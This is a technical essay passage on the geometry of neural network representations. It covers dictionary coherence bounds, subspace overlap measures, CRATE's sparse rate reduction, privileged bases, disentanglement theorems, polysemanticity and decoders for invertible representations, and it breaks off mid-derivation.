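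To see why, suppose that two different combinations of at most $k$ atoms gave the same vector. Their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ atoms that equals zero, so those atoms would be linearly dependent. Each row of their Gram matrix has a 1 on the diagonal and at most $2k-1$ other entries, none larger than $\mu$ in absolute value. If $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, the diagonal entry is larger than the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. A matrix with this property is invertible, so the atoms are linearly independent, which contradicts the assumption. Rearranging $(2k-1)\mu < 1$ gives the condition.

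For red, wheels, fur and text, $\mu = 0.58$, so the condition guarantees unique recovery only when one feature is active. With two active features, different combinations can produce the same vector. Text at strength 1.73 together with red at strength −1 gives $(0,1,1)$, as do wheels and fur at strength 1 each.

Now take 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions. If some arrangement reached the Welch bound of 0.031, the condition would guarantee 16 active features. Random directions have a mutual coherence near 0.19, which guarantees only 3. A better arrangement cannot help much, because the Welch bound approaches $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of directions grows. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) points out that the guarantee therefore never exceeds roughly $\sqrt{d}/2$ features, which is about 14 for this width. (The 16 is slightly higher because 3,072 is only four times 768.)

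### Why the guarantee is so pessimistic

Three active features would be very few for a language model, but the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Mutual coherence measures only the worst pair of atoms, and the proof assumes that every pair among the $2k$ atoms could be that bad.

A sharper condition uses the spark of the dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. A combination of $k$ atoms is unique if $k$ is less than half the spark. *Sparse Approximation, List Decoding, and Uncertainty Principles* (2014) gives both this condition and the coherence condition. Any 768 random directions in 768 dimensions are linearly independent with probability 1, so the spark is 769, and combinations of up to 384 atoms are unique. For the same dictionary, the coherence condition guaranteed uniqueness only for combinations of up to 3 atoms.

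The spark is hard to compute for a given dictionary, whereas mutual coherence takes one matrix multiplication. The spark also guarantees only uniqueness, so a little noise might make a very different combination fit almost as well, and finding the right one could take an exhaustive search. *Theory and Applications of Compressed Sensing* (2012) lists several measures between these two. One of them, the Babel function, adds up an atom's largest cosines with several other atoms instead of assuming that they all equal the maximum.

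The typical error in a readout can be much smaller than the worst case. Suppose that 16 features with random directions in a 768-dimensional space are active at strength 1, and that a later layer reads one of them by projecting the activation onto its direction. Each of the other 15 features adds an error equal to the cosine between its direction and the one being read. If all 15 cosines were 0.19 with the same sign, the total error would be 2.85, nearly three times the signal. But random cosines are mostly much smaller and have mixed signs, so they largely cancel, and the typical error is $\sqrt{15/768} \approx 0.14$.

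Decoders that exploit sparsity do better still. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes guarantees based on restricted isometry, which requires every small group of atoms to behave almost like an orthogonal set. Suitable random dictionaries have this property once the width is proportional to $k\log(N/k)$, and minimising the $\ell^1$ norm then recovers every combination of $k$ atoms exactly. A proof that relies on mutual coherence needs a width of order $k^2$. If only nearly every combination must be recovered, a formula by Donoho and Jared Tanner gives a limit of roughly 200 active features for 3,072 random directions in 768 dimensions without noise.

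Ambiguity also depends on whether strengths can be negative. The ambiguous example above used red at strength −1, which makes no sense if a strength measures how much red is present. If strengths must be nonnegative, any two of the four features can be active without ambiguity. Mutual coherence doesn't reflect this because it uses the absolute value of the cosine, so −0.5 and 0.5 count the same.

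The typical error of 0.14 relies on cosines cancelling, though, and they may cancel less in a trained network than in a random one. If features that often fire together also have directions with positive cosines between them, as "dog" and "golden retriever" plausibly do, their errors add up. Working out how much interference occurs in practice therefore requires knowing which features are active together, as well as their cosines.

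### Overlap between subspaces

Ma's group is mainly interested in subspaces, and a single cosine is not enough to measure how incoherent two subspaces are. For instance, two planes through the origin in three-dimensional space always share a line, even when they meet at a right angle.

Principal angles measure how closely two subspaces align. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, 2026) defines them one at a time. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way, using only vectors orthogonal to those already chosen, until no dimensions are left.

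In practice nobody has to search. Write orthonormal bases of two $p$-dimensional subspaces as the columns of $U_i$ and $U_j$. The cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of $U_i^\top U_j$, the factors by which this matrix stretches or shrinks vectors along its own special directions. There are several ways to turn them into one number:

- The largest singular value is the cosine of the smallest angle. It is close to 1 if the subspaces nearly share even one direction.
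- The projection kernel is the sum of the squared cosines, which runs from 0 for orthogonal subspaces to $p$ for identical ones.
- Subspace affinity is the square root of the projection kernel, often after division by $p$ so that it runs from 0 to 1.
- Block coherence is the largest singular value found among all pairs in a set of subspaces. Some definitions also divide it by $p$.

As an example, take two planes in four dimensions. The first contains the axes $(1,0,0,0)$ and $(0,1,0,0)$. The second contains $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 0)$ and $(0,0,0,1)$. With these vectors as bases,

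$$U_1^\top U_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are 0.8 and 0, so the principal angles are about 37 and 90 degrees. The projection kernel is 0.64 and the normalised affinity is $\sqrt{0.64/2} \approx 0.57$.

Now describe the same planes with different bases. For the first, use $(1,1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1,0,0)/\sqrt{2}$. For the second, use $(0.8, 0, 0.6, 1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(0.8, 0, 0.6, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. Then

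$$U_1^\top U_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The planes and their singular values, 0.8 and 0, are unchanged, but the largest entry has fallen by half. The effect grows with the dimension. Two 64-dimensional subspaces can share a direction completely while every entry of $U_1^\top U_2$ is $1/64 \approx 0.016$. The singular values can therefore show an overlap that is easy to miss from the entries.

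Random subspaces also overlap more than one might expect. Each attention head in the smallest GPT-2 reads from and writes to 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional space. For two random subspaces of this size, the typical entry of $U_i^\top U_j$ is 0.036, but the largest singular value is about 0.55, so the smallest angle between them is about 56 degrees. Their normalised affinity is about 0.29.

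Yamagiwa and colleagues use random subspaces as a reference in this way. They apply the projection kernel to heads in different layers of GPT-2 and two other small language models, comparing the subspace an earlier head writes to with the subspace a later head reads from. In GPT-2, they found high overlap between several heads that earlier research had shown to work together to identify who receives an object in a sentence. This overlap is useful because it lets one head pass information to another. CRATE's demand for incoherence applies instead to subspaces within a single layer.

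### What the CRATE picture shows

The derivation of CRATE assumes that each layer has $K$ incoherent subspaces, one for each attention head, with bases $U_1, \dots, U_K$. Training adjusts these matrices but doesn't force the subspaces to be incoherent, so Yu and colleagues checked whether they were. They scaled every column of every $U_k$ to length 1, placed the matrices side by side, and multiplied the transpose of the combined matrix by the matrix itself. Block $(i,j)$ of the resulting Gram matrix is $U_i^\top U_j$. They displayed the Gram matrix as an image for different layers of a trained image classifier.

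They conclude that the learned subspaces are approximately incoherent and become more so in later layers. They take the trend as a sign that later layers separate the token representations better.

This is encouraging, but it is much weaker evidence than a measurement. Yu and colleagues used CRATE-Tiny, the smallest version of the model, and showed only four randomly chosen directions from each subspace to keep the image legible. They did not quantify the overlap or compare it with the overlap between random subspaces. In a space with a few hundred dimensions, random directions typically have cosines around 0.05, so an image of random subspaces would also look mostly blank outside the diagonal.

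The image also displays individual entries, which depend on the choice of basis. In the idealised CRATE layer, rotating the basis within one head's subspace changes the colours in the image but not the layer's output. Scaling the columns to length 1 does not fully solve this either, because they may still not be orthogonal to one another, and the singular values of a block are the cosines of principal angles only when the columns are orthonormal.

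The trend across layers is more informative. The network's width is the same at every layer, so a random baseline would be flat, and a visible decrease in overlap suggests that training had some effect. One could test this more strongly with little computation by orthonormalising each $U_k$, computing the largest singular value and the affinity for every pair, and plotting both by layer next to the values for random subspaces.

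### Which inner product?

All of these measures use the ordinary inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) question whether this is the right inner product for language models.

To predict the next word, a language model turns the context $x$ into a vector $\lambda(x)$ and uses a fixed vector $\gamma(y)$ for each word $y$. The probability of a word is proportional to $\exp(\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y))$. Multiplying every word vector by an invertible matrix $A$ and every context vector by the transpose of $A^{-1}$ leaves the products $\lambda(x)^\top\gamma(y)$, and therefore all predictions, unchanged, but it can change the angles between word vectors. Since the training loss depends only on the predictions, it doesn't determine these angles.

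Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product by its meaning. They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely without the other. Language and gender are an example, as "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" show. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not separable, because a word can't make both changes at once. A causal inner product is one that makes all causally separable concepts orthogonal. Under some assumptions, including that separable concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, they arrive at

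$$\langle u, v\rangle_C = u^\top \mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}v,$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the covariance matrix of the word vectors. The derivation leaves $d$ numbers undetermined, and this formula comes from setting them all to 1, for which Park and colleagues say they have no principle. Using it is equivalent to whitening, which stretches and squeezes the space until the word vectors vary equally in all directions.

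Whitening can turn overlap into orthogonality. Suppose that two independent features of variance 1 lie along $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, and every vector is a sum of the two. The ordinary cosine between the directions is 0.71. The covariance matrix and its inverse are

$$\mathrm{Cov} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mathrm{Cov}^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 2\end{pmatrix},$$

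and the new inner product of $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$ is $1 - 1 = 0$. The reverse can happen as well. If two features lie along the neuron axes but their strengths have a correlation of 0.8, whitening changes their cosine from 0 to −0.8. After whitening, a cosine partly measures correlation in the data, so the statistical and geometric notions become mixed again.

The Welch bound still applies under any inner product, because changing the inner product amounts to applying a linear map to all the directions, which leaves $N$ directions in $d$ dimensions. For 3,072 features in 768 dimensions, some pair always has a cosine of at least 0.031.

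Park and colleagues tested their inner product on 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. Most pairs were nearly orthogonal, but groups of related concepts, such as verb forms or pairs of languages, overlapped. Adding the male-to-female vector to the context made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without making the capitalised "King" more likely.

The post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the near-orthogonality is almost automatic. It repeats experiments from a follow-up paper by Park and others on the model Gemma-2B, but with concepts that should not show the same geometry. Words for joy were nearly orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions. Categories made of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", gave similar results, as did word vectors from an untrained model. This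 happens partly because whitening pushes word vectors apart whatever they mean, and partly because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal anyway.

The objection seems right about the near-zero entries. Random directions would not produce the overlapping blocks, but some of that structure may come from simple arithmetic. The vectors for French-to-German and French-to-Spanish both subtract French words. If those words are the same and all the word vectors are orthogonal and equally long, the two differences have a cosine of 0.5 regardless of what the model has learned. The experiments in which Park and colleagues changed the model's predictions are better evidence, because they don't depend on how anyone measures angles. The objection also applies to later work such as *When Language Representations Interact* (2026), which treats near-zero values of the causal inner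 product as a sign that concepts are separable.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) classifies measures by which changes of coordinates leave them unchanged. Every invertible linear map preserves the dimensions of subspaces and of their intersections, but only rotations and uniform changes of scale preserve cosines and principal angles. How much this matters depends on the part of the network. Attention compares "query" and "key" vectors only through their products, so one can transform the queries and make a compensating change to the keys without affecting the output. The paper gives the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosines. KeyDiff could discard different tokens in two models that compute exactly the same function.

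Yao and colleagues accept that a trained model has one particular set of weights and that its angles are facts about that model. But they want evidence that the angles stay similar across training runs before anyone draws broader conclusions from them.

The ordinary inner product is the natural choice for the goal of Ma's group because their objective already depends on it. The coding rate measures errors by ordinary distance, and the $\ell^1$ penalty applies to the activations of individual neurons. An interpretability researcher who wants to know whether reading one feature also picks up another may not need an inner product. They can instead use the product $v_i^\top w_j$, where $v_i$ is the vector a later layer uses to read feature $i$ and $w_j$ is the direction of feature $j$. This product stays the same under a change of coordinates because the changes to $v_i$ and $w_j$ cancel.

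In the example with directions $(1,0)$ and $(1,1)$, a layer can read the first feature without interference from the second, even though the directions overlap. It uses the readout vector $(1,-1)$, which gives 1 for the first direction and 0 for the second. This readout is more sensitive to noise because the vector has length 1.41 instead of 1.

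## Sparsity along the neuron axes

Features can be orthogonal and still be spread across several neurons, as in the three-neuron example. Rate reduction can't detect this because its value stays the same when the features are rotated.

### Why rate reduction cannot find the axes

Let $Q$ be a rotation matrix, so $Q^\top Q = I$. Rotating the data and the subspaces together turns $Z$ into $QZ$ and each basis $U_k$ into $QU_k$. With $\alpha = d/(n\epsilon^2)$, the determinant in the coding rate of all tokens becomes

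$$\det(I + \alpha QZZ^\top Q^\top) = \det\left(Q(I + \alpha ZZ^\top)Q^\top\right) = \det(I + \alpha ZZ^\top).$$

The coding rates of the separate parts depend only on the products $U_k^\top Z$, and $(QU_k)^\top(QZ) = U_k^\top Z$. Both terms of the rate reduction therefore stay the same.

For example, take two orthogonal lines in a layer with two neurons, with two tokens of length 1 on each line. As before, $\epsilon^2 = 0.5$, and the rate reduction is the version with learned subspaces.

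| | Lines on the neuron axes | Lines rotated by 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | (1, 0) twice, (0, 1) twice | (0.71, 0.71) twice, (−0.71, 0.71) twice |
| Rate reduction in nats | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Nonzero entries | 4 | 8 |
| $\ell^1$ total | 4 | 5.66 |
| Rate reduction minus 0.05 × $\ell^1$ total | 0.21 | 0.12 |

The last row is an example of sparse rate reduction. In general, Yu and colleagues look for the network $f$ that maximises the average of

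$$R(Z) - R^c(Z \mid U_{[K]}) - \lambda\lVert Z\rVert_1, \qquad Z = f(X),$$

where $X$ is the input and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. CRATE does not maximise this expression directly but takes small steps towards it, layer by layer.

The penalty can align a subspace with a group of neurons, but it can't always align the directions inside the subspace. Suppose a token lies in a $p$-dimensional subspace, with Gaussian coordinates that have the same standard deviation $\sigma$ in every direction. Its expected $\ell^1$ norm is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}\sum_j r_j$, where $r_j$ is the length of row $j$ of $U_k$. The squares of these lengths add up to $p$ and no length exceeds 1, so the lengths add up to at least $p$. They add up to exactly $p$ only if each is 0 or 1, which means the subspace is spanned by $p$ neuron axes. Rotating the basis within those $p$ neurons doesn't change the expected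 norm. So under the Gaussian model the penalty can give "animals" its own block of neurons, but it doesn't favor giving "dog" one neuron in the block and "cat" another.

*Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) applied an $\ell^1$ penalty to the neurons of small networks. Too strong a penalty hurt performance on the task, while too weak a penalty left more neurons polysemantic. Starting the neurons with negative biases, so that they were mostly off, worked about as well as the best penalty.

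### Three meanings of "sparse"

Researchers use the word "sparse" for at least three different things:

- Few active neurons. For a given input, most entries of the activation vector are zero. This is what the penalty of Yu and colleagues measures, and it depends on the neuron axes.
- Few active atoms. The activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a dictionary. The sparse autoencoders that Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) use in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* penalise the strengths of these atoms, not the activations of the original neurons. Rotating the activations and the atoms together leaves the strengths unchanged.
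- Few nonzero weights. Each neuron has few connections. This is a property of the network and does not depend on the input.

The activation vector $(0.71, 0.71)$ has two active neurons, but a dictionary that contains its direction can represent it with one atom. A layer that copies its input needs only one nonzero weight per neuron, but all its neurons are active if the input has no zeros.

None of these guarantees that a neuron has only one meaning. A neuron could respond to dogs in some pictures and aeroplanes in others, even if only a few neurons are active in any one picture.

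### When the neuron axes are special

Interpretability researchers say that a layer has a privileged basis if something in the network or its training treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. A penalty on individual neurons creates a privileged basis by design. In an ordinary network, only some layers have one.

The clearest reason the neuron axes matter is a nonlinearity that acts on each neuron separately. The common ReLU function replaces negative entries with zero, so it turns $(1,-1)$ into $(1,0)$. But if we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back returns $(1,-1)$. The result depends on the axes, so rotating such a layer generally changes what the network computes.

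This gives the network a reason to align features with neurons, but the reason may be weak. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that if features are rare, two seldom occur together, so misalignment seldom causes errors. Regularisation or noise in training may then matter more. The post also cites an attempt to explain the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model automatically, in which short explanations written by GPT-4 captured more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons, less than 2%.

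The residual stream is the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer, with each layer adding its output. Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, a few of its coordinates had values up to 20 times larger than any other. This is surprising because the stream's axes should have no special role. Layers read from the stream and write to it through matrices, so one can rotate the stream, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get practically the same function.

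*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. The paper treats the entries of each activation vector as a sample and measures their kurtosis, which is high when a few values are extreme. Features along random directions should give a kurtosis of about 3, the value for a bell curve. The measured kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 after a random rotation, so the extreme values were aligned with the neuron axes.

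They then ruled out two explanations for the extreme values. The first was layer normalisation, a rescaling step that depends slightly on the axes. The extreme values remained when they replaced it with a version that does not depend on the axes. The second was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. They trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers, and these models performed as well as the original, but the kurtosis of their residual streams was about 3.

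That left the Adam optimiser as the most likely cause. Adam scales each weight's update separately, using a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so it depends on the axes, unlike plain gradient descent. Elhage and colleagues did not test this directly, but later experiments support it. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* reproduced the effect in a language model with 12 million parameters and found that it disappeared with stochastic gradient descent. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) kept Adam but computed its running estimates in a rotated basis, which almost eliminated the extreme activations. *S2D* (2026) concludes from several such results that the extreme magnitudes are avoidable products of the optimiser that the models don't need.

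So the axes of the residual stream are special in practice, although the architecture doesn't require it. But this isn't evidence that features lie along them, because a few huge coordinates can raise the kurtosis while ordinary features are spread over all the others.

### Can the data determine the axes?

Disentanglement researchers study how to make each neuron respond to only one factor of variation, such as an object's colour or position. If the factors are unknown, the right directions somehow have to be inferred from the data.

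Independent component analysis shows that this is sometimes possible. Suppose two neurons record separate coin flips as $+1$ or $-1$. The four possible activation vectors are the corners of a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees makes each coordinate $-1.41$, 0 or $1.41$. The coordinates are still uncorrelated, but they are no longer independent, because one is zero exactly when the other is not. Looking for independent coordinates therefore recovers the original axes, up to their order and signs. This works for linear mixtures of independent factors as long as at most one is Gaussian. Two independent Gaussians of equal variance have the same joint distribution after any rotation, which is also why the penalty could not separate "dog" from "cat" above.

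When the mixture is nonlinear, independence is not enough to identify the factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that for any two or more independent factors $z$ with a probability density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps $f$ such that $f(z)$ has the same distribution as $z$, but almost everywhere each entry of $f(z)$ depends on every entry of $z$. For example, one can stretch each factor until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. A model based on $z$ and a model based on $f(z)$ can then produce the same data, so no method that uses only the data can determine which model is right.

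They also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The random seed and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method. They could not reliably identify the good models without labels for the true factors, and they found no evidence that disentangled representations reduce the amount of data needed to learn later tasks.

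The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice, because it covers arbitrary data and, as *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes, real data may have structure that leads some models to the true factors. But something has to favour one set of axes over the others. In sparse rate reduction, the $\ell^1$ penalty does this, so the question is whether the axes it favours are the meaningful ones.

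A sparsity penalty may not align neurons with factors that are always active. Take two independent factors, each uniformly distributed between $-1$ and 1. With one neuron for each factor, the average $\ell^1$ norm is 1. After a rotation by 45 degrees it is 0.94, so the penalty is lower when each neuron mixes the two factors. *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues, 2022) confirmed in simulations that a sparsity penalty does not disentangle uniform factors. It did disentangle categories, where only one is present at a time.

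Rare independent features seldom occur together, so they are closer to mutually exclusive categories. Suppose two features are each present with probability $p$, independently and at strength 1. The average $\ell^1$ norm is $2p$ with one neuron per feature and $\sqrt{2}\,p(2-p)$ after a rotation by 45 degrees. Separate neurons give the lower norm when $p$ is below about 0.59. The $\ell^1$ penalty therefore suits features like "dog", which are absent from most inputs, better than features like brightness, which every picture has to some degree.

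### Non-negative neurons

Whittington and colleagues propose a different reason for neurons to specialise. Biological neurons can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. ReLU activations are also non-negative, and one can add a penalty on their squared size.

The earlier example of two uniform factors, $e_1$ and $e_2$, shows why this might help. A neuron that represents $e_1$ alone needs a bias of 1 to stay non-negative, so its activation is $e_1 + 1$. Two such neurons, one for each factor, have an average energy (sum of squared activations) of $2(\tfrac13 + 1) \approx 2.67$. The mixed neurons $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$ carry the same information, but each can fall to $-1.41$ and so needs a bias of 1.41, which raises their average energy to $2(\tfrac13 + 2) \approx 4.67$.

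Whittington and colleagues prove that this holds generally for independent factors with equal variances and the same symmetric range. If the activations are a linear function of the factors plus a bias, and their total variance is fixed, then each neuron in the lowest-energy non-negative representation encodes at most one factor.

A second theorem covers networks whose input is only a mixture of the factors, but its published version was wrong. A later correction adds the assumption that the activations are linear in the factors, and gives a counterexample to show that the theorem fails without it. In the counterexample, four ReLU neurons represent the positive and negative parts of $(e_1 + e_2)/\sqrt2$ and $(e_1 - e_2)/\sqrt2$. They need no biases and use half the energy of the best linear representation, even though every neuron mixes both factors. Splitting $e_1$ and $e_2$ in the same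 way uses the same amount of energy, so minimising energy does not determine which of the two sets of axes the network uses in this case.

The argument is weaker for real ReLU networks because they are not linear, so for them it rests on experiments. Whittington and colleagues trained small networks on six independent factors and found specialised neurons only when they combined non-negativity with penalties on activations and weights. Networks with five hidden layers also developed specialised neurons, but only in the later layers when the inputs were a nonlinear function of the factors.

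*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) derives exactly when specialised neurons are optimal in a linear autoencoder with these constraints. This depends mainly on whether the factors can reach their extreme values together, rather than on whether they are independent. Suppose two uncorrelated factors each have a minimum of $-1$. Two separate neurons need biases of 1 each, whose squares add up to 2. If both factors can be $-1$ at once, a neuron that adds them needs a bias of 2, with a square of 4, so separate neurons are better. But if the sum never falls below $-1.2$, the mixed neuron needs a bias of only 1.2, with a square of 1.44, so mixing is better.

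The full condition covers every weighting of the factors and accounts for their correlations. Because the condition depends on extremes, removing a single data point can change the best representation from specialised to mixed. Dorrell and colleagues found a similar pattern in nonlinear networks trained to report a bright pixel's position as a region and a place within that region. Removing the corner combinations of the two answers made the neurons much more mixed, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not.

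The second theorem of Whittington and colleagues and the theorem of Dorrell and colleagues both assume at least as many neurons as factors. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* similarly argues that disentanglement research in general mostly assumes a small number of important factors, so its methods may not work for a network with more features than dimensions.

### Looking in a rotated basis

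The LessWrong post on CRATE expresses the hope that axis-aligned features would make a network easy to interpret. One could reply that the axes don't matter, because a researcher can rotate the activations before looking at them. If the features are orthogonal and there are no more of them than neurons, some rotation puts each feature on its own axis without losing information.

The reply is right about reading features if someone can find the rotation. This is often easy with labelled examples, because one can fit a direction to each known feature. Without labels, finding the rotation requires assumptions such as independence or sparsity. CRATE's weights already provide some of this information, because each attention head has a matrix $U_k$ that specifies its subspace, whether or not that subspace lines up with any neurons.

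But understanding a network also means following what it does with its features, and a rotation that makes the features easier to name can make the next step of the computation harder to describe. In the ReLU example, where $(1,-1)$ becomes $(1,0)$, each output depends on one input along the neuron axes. In a basis rotated by 45 degrees, each output can depend on both inputs. This is less of a problem in the residual stream, because layers read from it through matrices that can absorb the rotation.

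Sometimes the neurons are already in a good basis for the computation, but not for the concepts a researcher has in mind. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small ReLU network that multiplies two numbers, using the identity

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2 - (x-y)^2}{4}.$$

In one network that multiplies two numbers, $x$ and $y$, the neurons respond to $x+y$ or $x-y$. They look polysemantic to someone who varies only one number at a time, even though there are just two quantities and no superposition. Rotating to $x$ and $y$ would give the neurons familiar labels but hide how the network multiplies.

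Axis alignment is useful for interpretability but not necessary for it. When a representation has more features than dimensions, the features cannot each have their own axis, either in the neuron basis or after a rotation.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A rotation can make neurons polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for every feature. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) describes another cause, called incidental polysemanticity. A network's weights are random at the start of training, so one neuron may by chance be the best match for two unrelated features, such as dogs and aeroplanes. Training then strengthens the neuron's connections to both features.

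An $\ell^1$ penalty on the activations can cause this. It shrinks small weights to zero while larger ones grow, until each feature depends on a single neuron. With $n$ features and $m$ neurons, any two features have a $1/m$ chance of starting with their largest weight on the same neuron. With 256 features and 1,024 neurons, about 32 pairs would be expected to do so.

In the toy model that Lecomte and colleagues studied, whether a neuron keeps two meanings depends on whether the two features push it in the same direction. If dogs and aeroplanes both push the neuron up, they interfere, and training separates them. If dogs push it up and aeroplanes push it down, a ReLU at the output removes the interference, so training does not separate them. The signs are opposite about half the time, which leaves about 16 neurons with two meanings even though 768 neurons are spare.

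This depends on the two features rarely occurring together. If many pictures contained both a dog and an aeroplane, their effects would cancel out and training would favour separating them. The example is a difficulty for the goal of Yu and colleagues, because some neurons are polysemantic even though every feature lies exactly on a neuron axis and few neurons are active at a time. Rotating the activations would not separate the two features, because they lie on the same line.

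Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can produce incidental polysemanticity, possibly because noise favours storing a feature redundantly across several neurons, which features then have to share. Polysemanticity can arise this way even when there are no more features than dimensions. Bereska and colleagues found that their measure of superposition fell when they trained networks with dropout, which randomly switches neurons off.

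Nobody knows how many polysemantic neurons in large language models have such causes. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives no demonstration from a real model and says that superposition probably explains a substantial fraction of polysemantic neurons. But some apparent cases of polysemanticity may have a simpler explanation. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined neurons that respond to different senses of the same word, such as a river bank and a bank that lends money. Most of them responded to the word itself, whatever its meaning, so a count of neurons shared between the two senses would overstate superposition.

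## Invertible representations

The last property on the list, consistency, concerns what a representation keeps. Without a particular task, no accuracy score can measure this, so Yu and colleagues propose decoding the representation. If a second network can rebuild the input from it, the representation must have kept what matters. They call decoding "perhaps the only way" to verify this.

A decoder also provides a check on the other objectives. Maximising rate reduction tends to expand each class into more dimensions, possibly more than the data have. *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* (2021), an earlier paper from Ma's group, uses a decoder to test whether the learned dimensions are necessary and sufficient.

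### What counts as recovery

Exact inversion returns every input unchanged. It requires the encoder to be injective, meaning no two inputs share a representation. Approximate inversion returns something close to each input, usually measured by mean squared error. Distributional recovery only requires the decoded outputs, taken together, to look like a new sample of the data. Yu and colleagues count either approximate inversion or distributional recovery as consistency.

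Recovering the distribution of inputs is much weaker than recovering each input. Suppose the inputs are $+1$ and $-1$, equally often, the encoder copies them, and the decoder flips the sign. The outputs have the same distribution as the inputs, but every output is wrong. A decoder that ignored the representation and chose $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability would also match the distribution. So distributional recovery alone doesn't show that the representation contains any information about the particular input.

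### What compression throws away

Suppose tokens lie along the first axis of a layer with two neurons, and a little noise pushes them off it. Projecting either $(2.05, 0.08)$ or $(2.05, -0.13)$ onto the axis gives $(2.05, 0)$, so no decoder can determine from the result which vector was projected.

Rate-distortion theory puts a price on keeping the noise. To store a Gaussian coordinate of variance $v$ with mean squared error $D$, one needs

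$$\max\left(0,\ \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{v}{D}\right)$$

bits on average. (The coding rate is a smoothed version of this formula, with 1 added inside the logarithm.) Take a layer with 768 neurons whose tokens lie in a 10-dimensional subspace, with variance 4 in each of its directions, and add noise of variance 0.01 in all 768 directions:

| Allowed squared error per direction | Bits for the 10 signal directions | Bits for the other 758 |
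|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 43 | 0 |
| 0.0001 | 76 | 2,518 |

At the stricter tolerance, about 97% of the bits describe noise, and exact recovery would take infinitely many bits. A compressed representation of continuous data can therefore be inverted only up to some tolerance, which someone has to choose. Squared error also measures the size of an error, not its importance, so a faint shadow on an X-ray may disappear along with the noise.

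### Closed-loop transcription

The obvious way to train a decoder is to compare its images with the originals pixel by pixel. However, pixel distance is a poor guide to whether two pictures look alike. *Closed-Loop Data Transcription to an LDR via Minimaxing Rate Reduction* avoids it by encoding the decoded image again and comparing the two sets of features. If $Z_j$ holds the features of the original images in class $j$, and $\hat Z_j$ those of the decoded images, the distance between them is

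$$\Delta R(Z_j, \hat Z_j) = R(Z_j \cup \hat Z_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(R(Z_j) + R(\hat Z_j)\right).$$

This allows the decoder to produce bad images that happen to have the right features. Training is therefore a game in which the decoder minimizes the distance and the encoder maximizes it, so that the encoder learns to detect the decoder's errors. The full objective also includes the rate reduction of both sets of features, which keeps the classes in separate subspaces.

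On CIFAR-10, the images had a Fréchet inception distance of 23.9, compared with 26.1 for a standard generative adversarial network with the same architecture. This distance compares the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower value means a closer match. Treating all classes as one improved it to 19.6 but made the features worse for classification. Accuracy on handwritten digits was 89.1%, compared with 98.3% with separate classes. With separate classes, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 80.7%, well below the 94.0% for rate reduction without a decoder, but the setups differ, so the decoder may not be the reason.

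At most, the objective forces the decoded images to have the same distribution as the originals. If the decoder returned every horse as a different horse, using each one once, the decoded set would equal the original set and the distance would be zero for every possible encoder. In fact, the distance is zero whenever the second moments of the two sets match. The paper acknowledges that nothing in the objective ties an individual image to its reconstruction. Its reconstructions of training images nevertheless preserve pose, shape and layout, and the digits come out almost identical. Why this happens is still an open question.

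### Running the compression backwards

The networks in that game were ordinary black boxes. For CRATE, Ma's group wanted a decoder whose layers they could derive, and they got one from the mathematics of denoising. If $\tilde z$ is a clean vector $z$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimate of $z$ in mean squared error is

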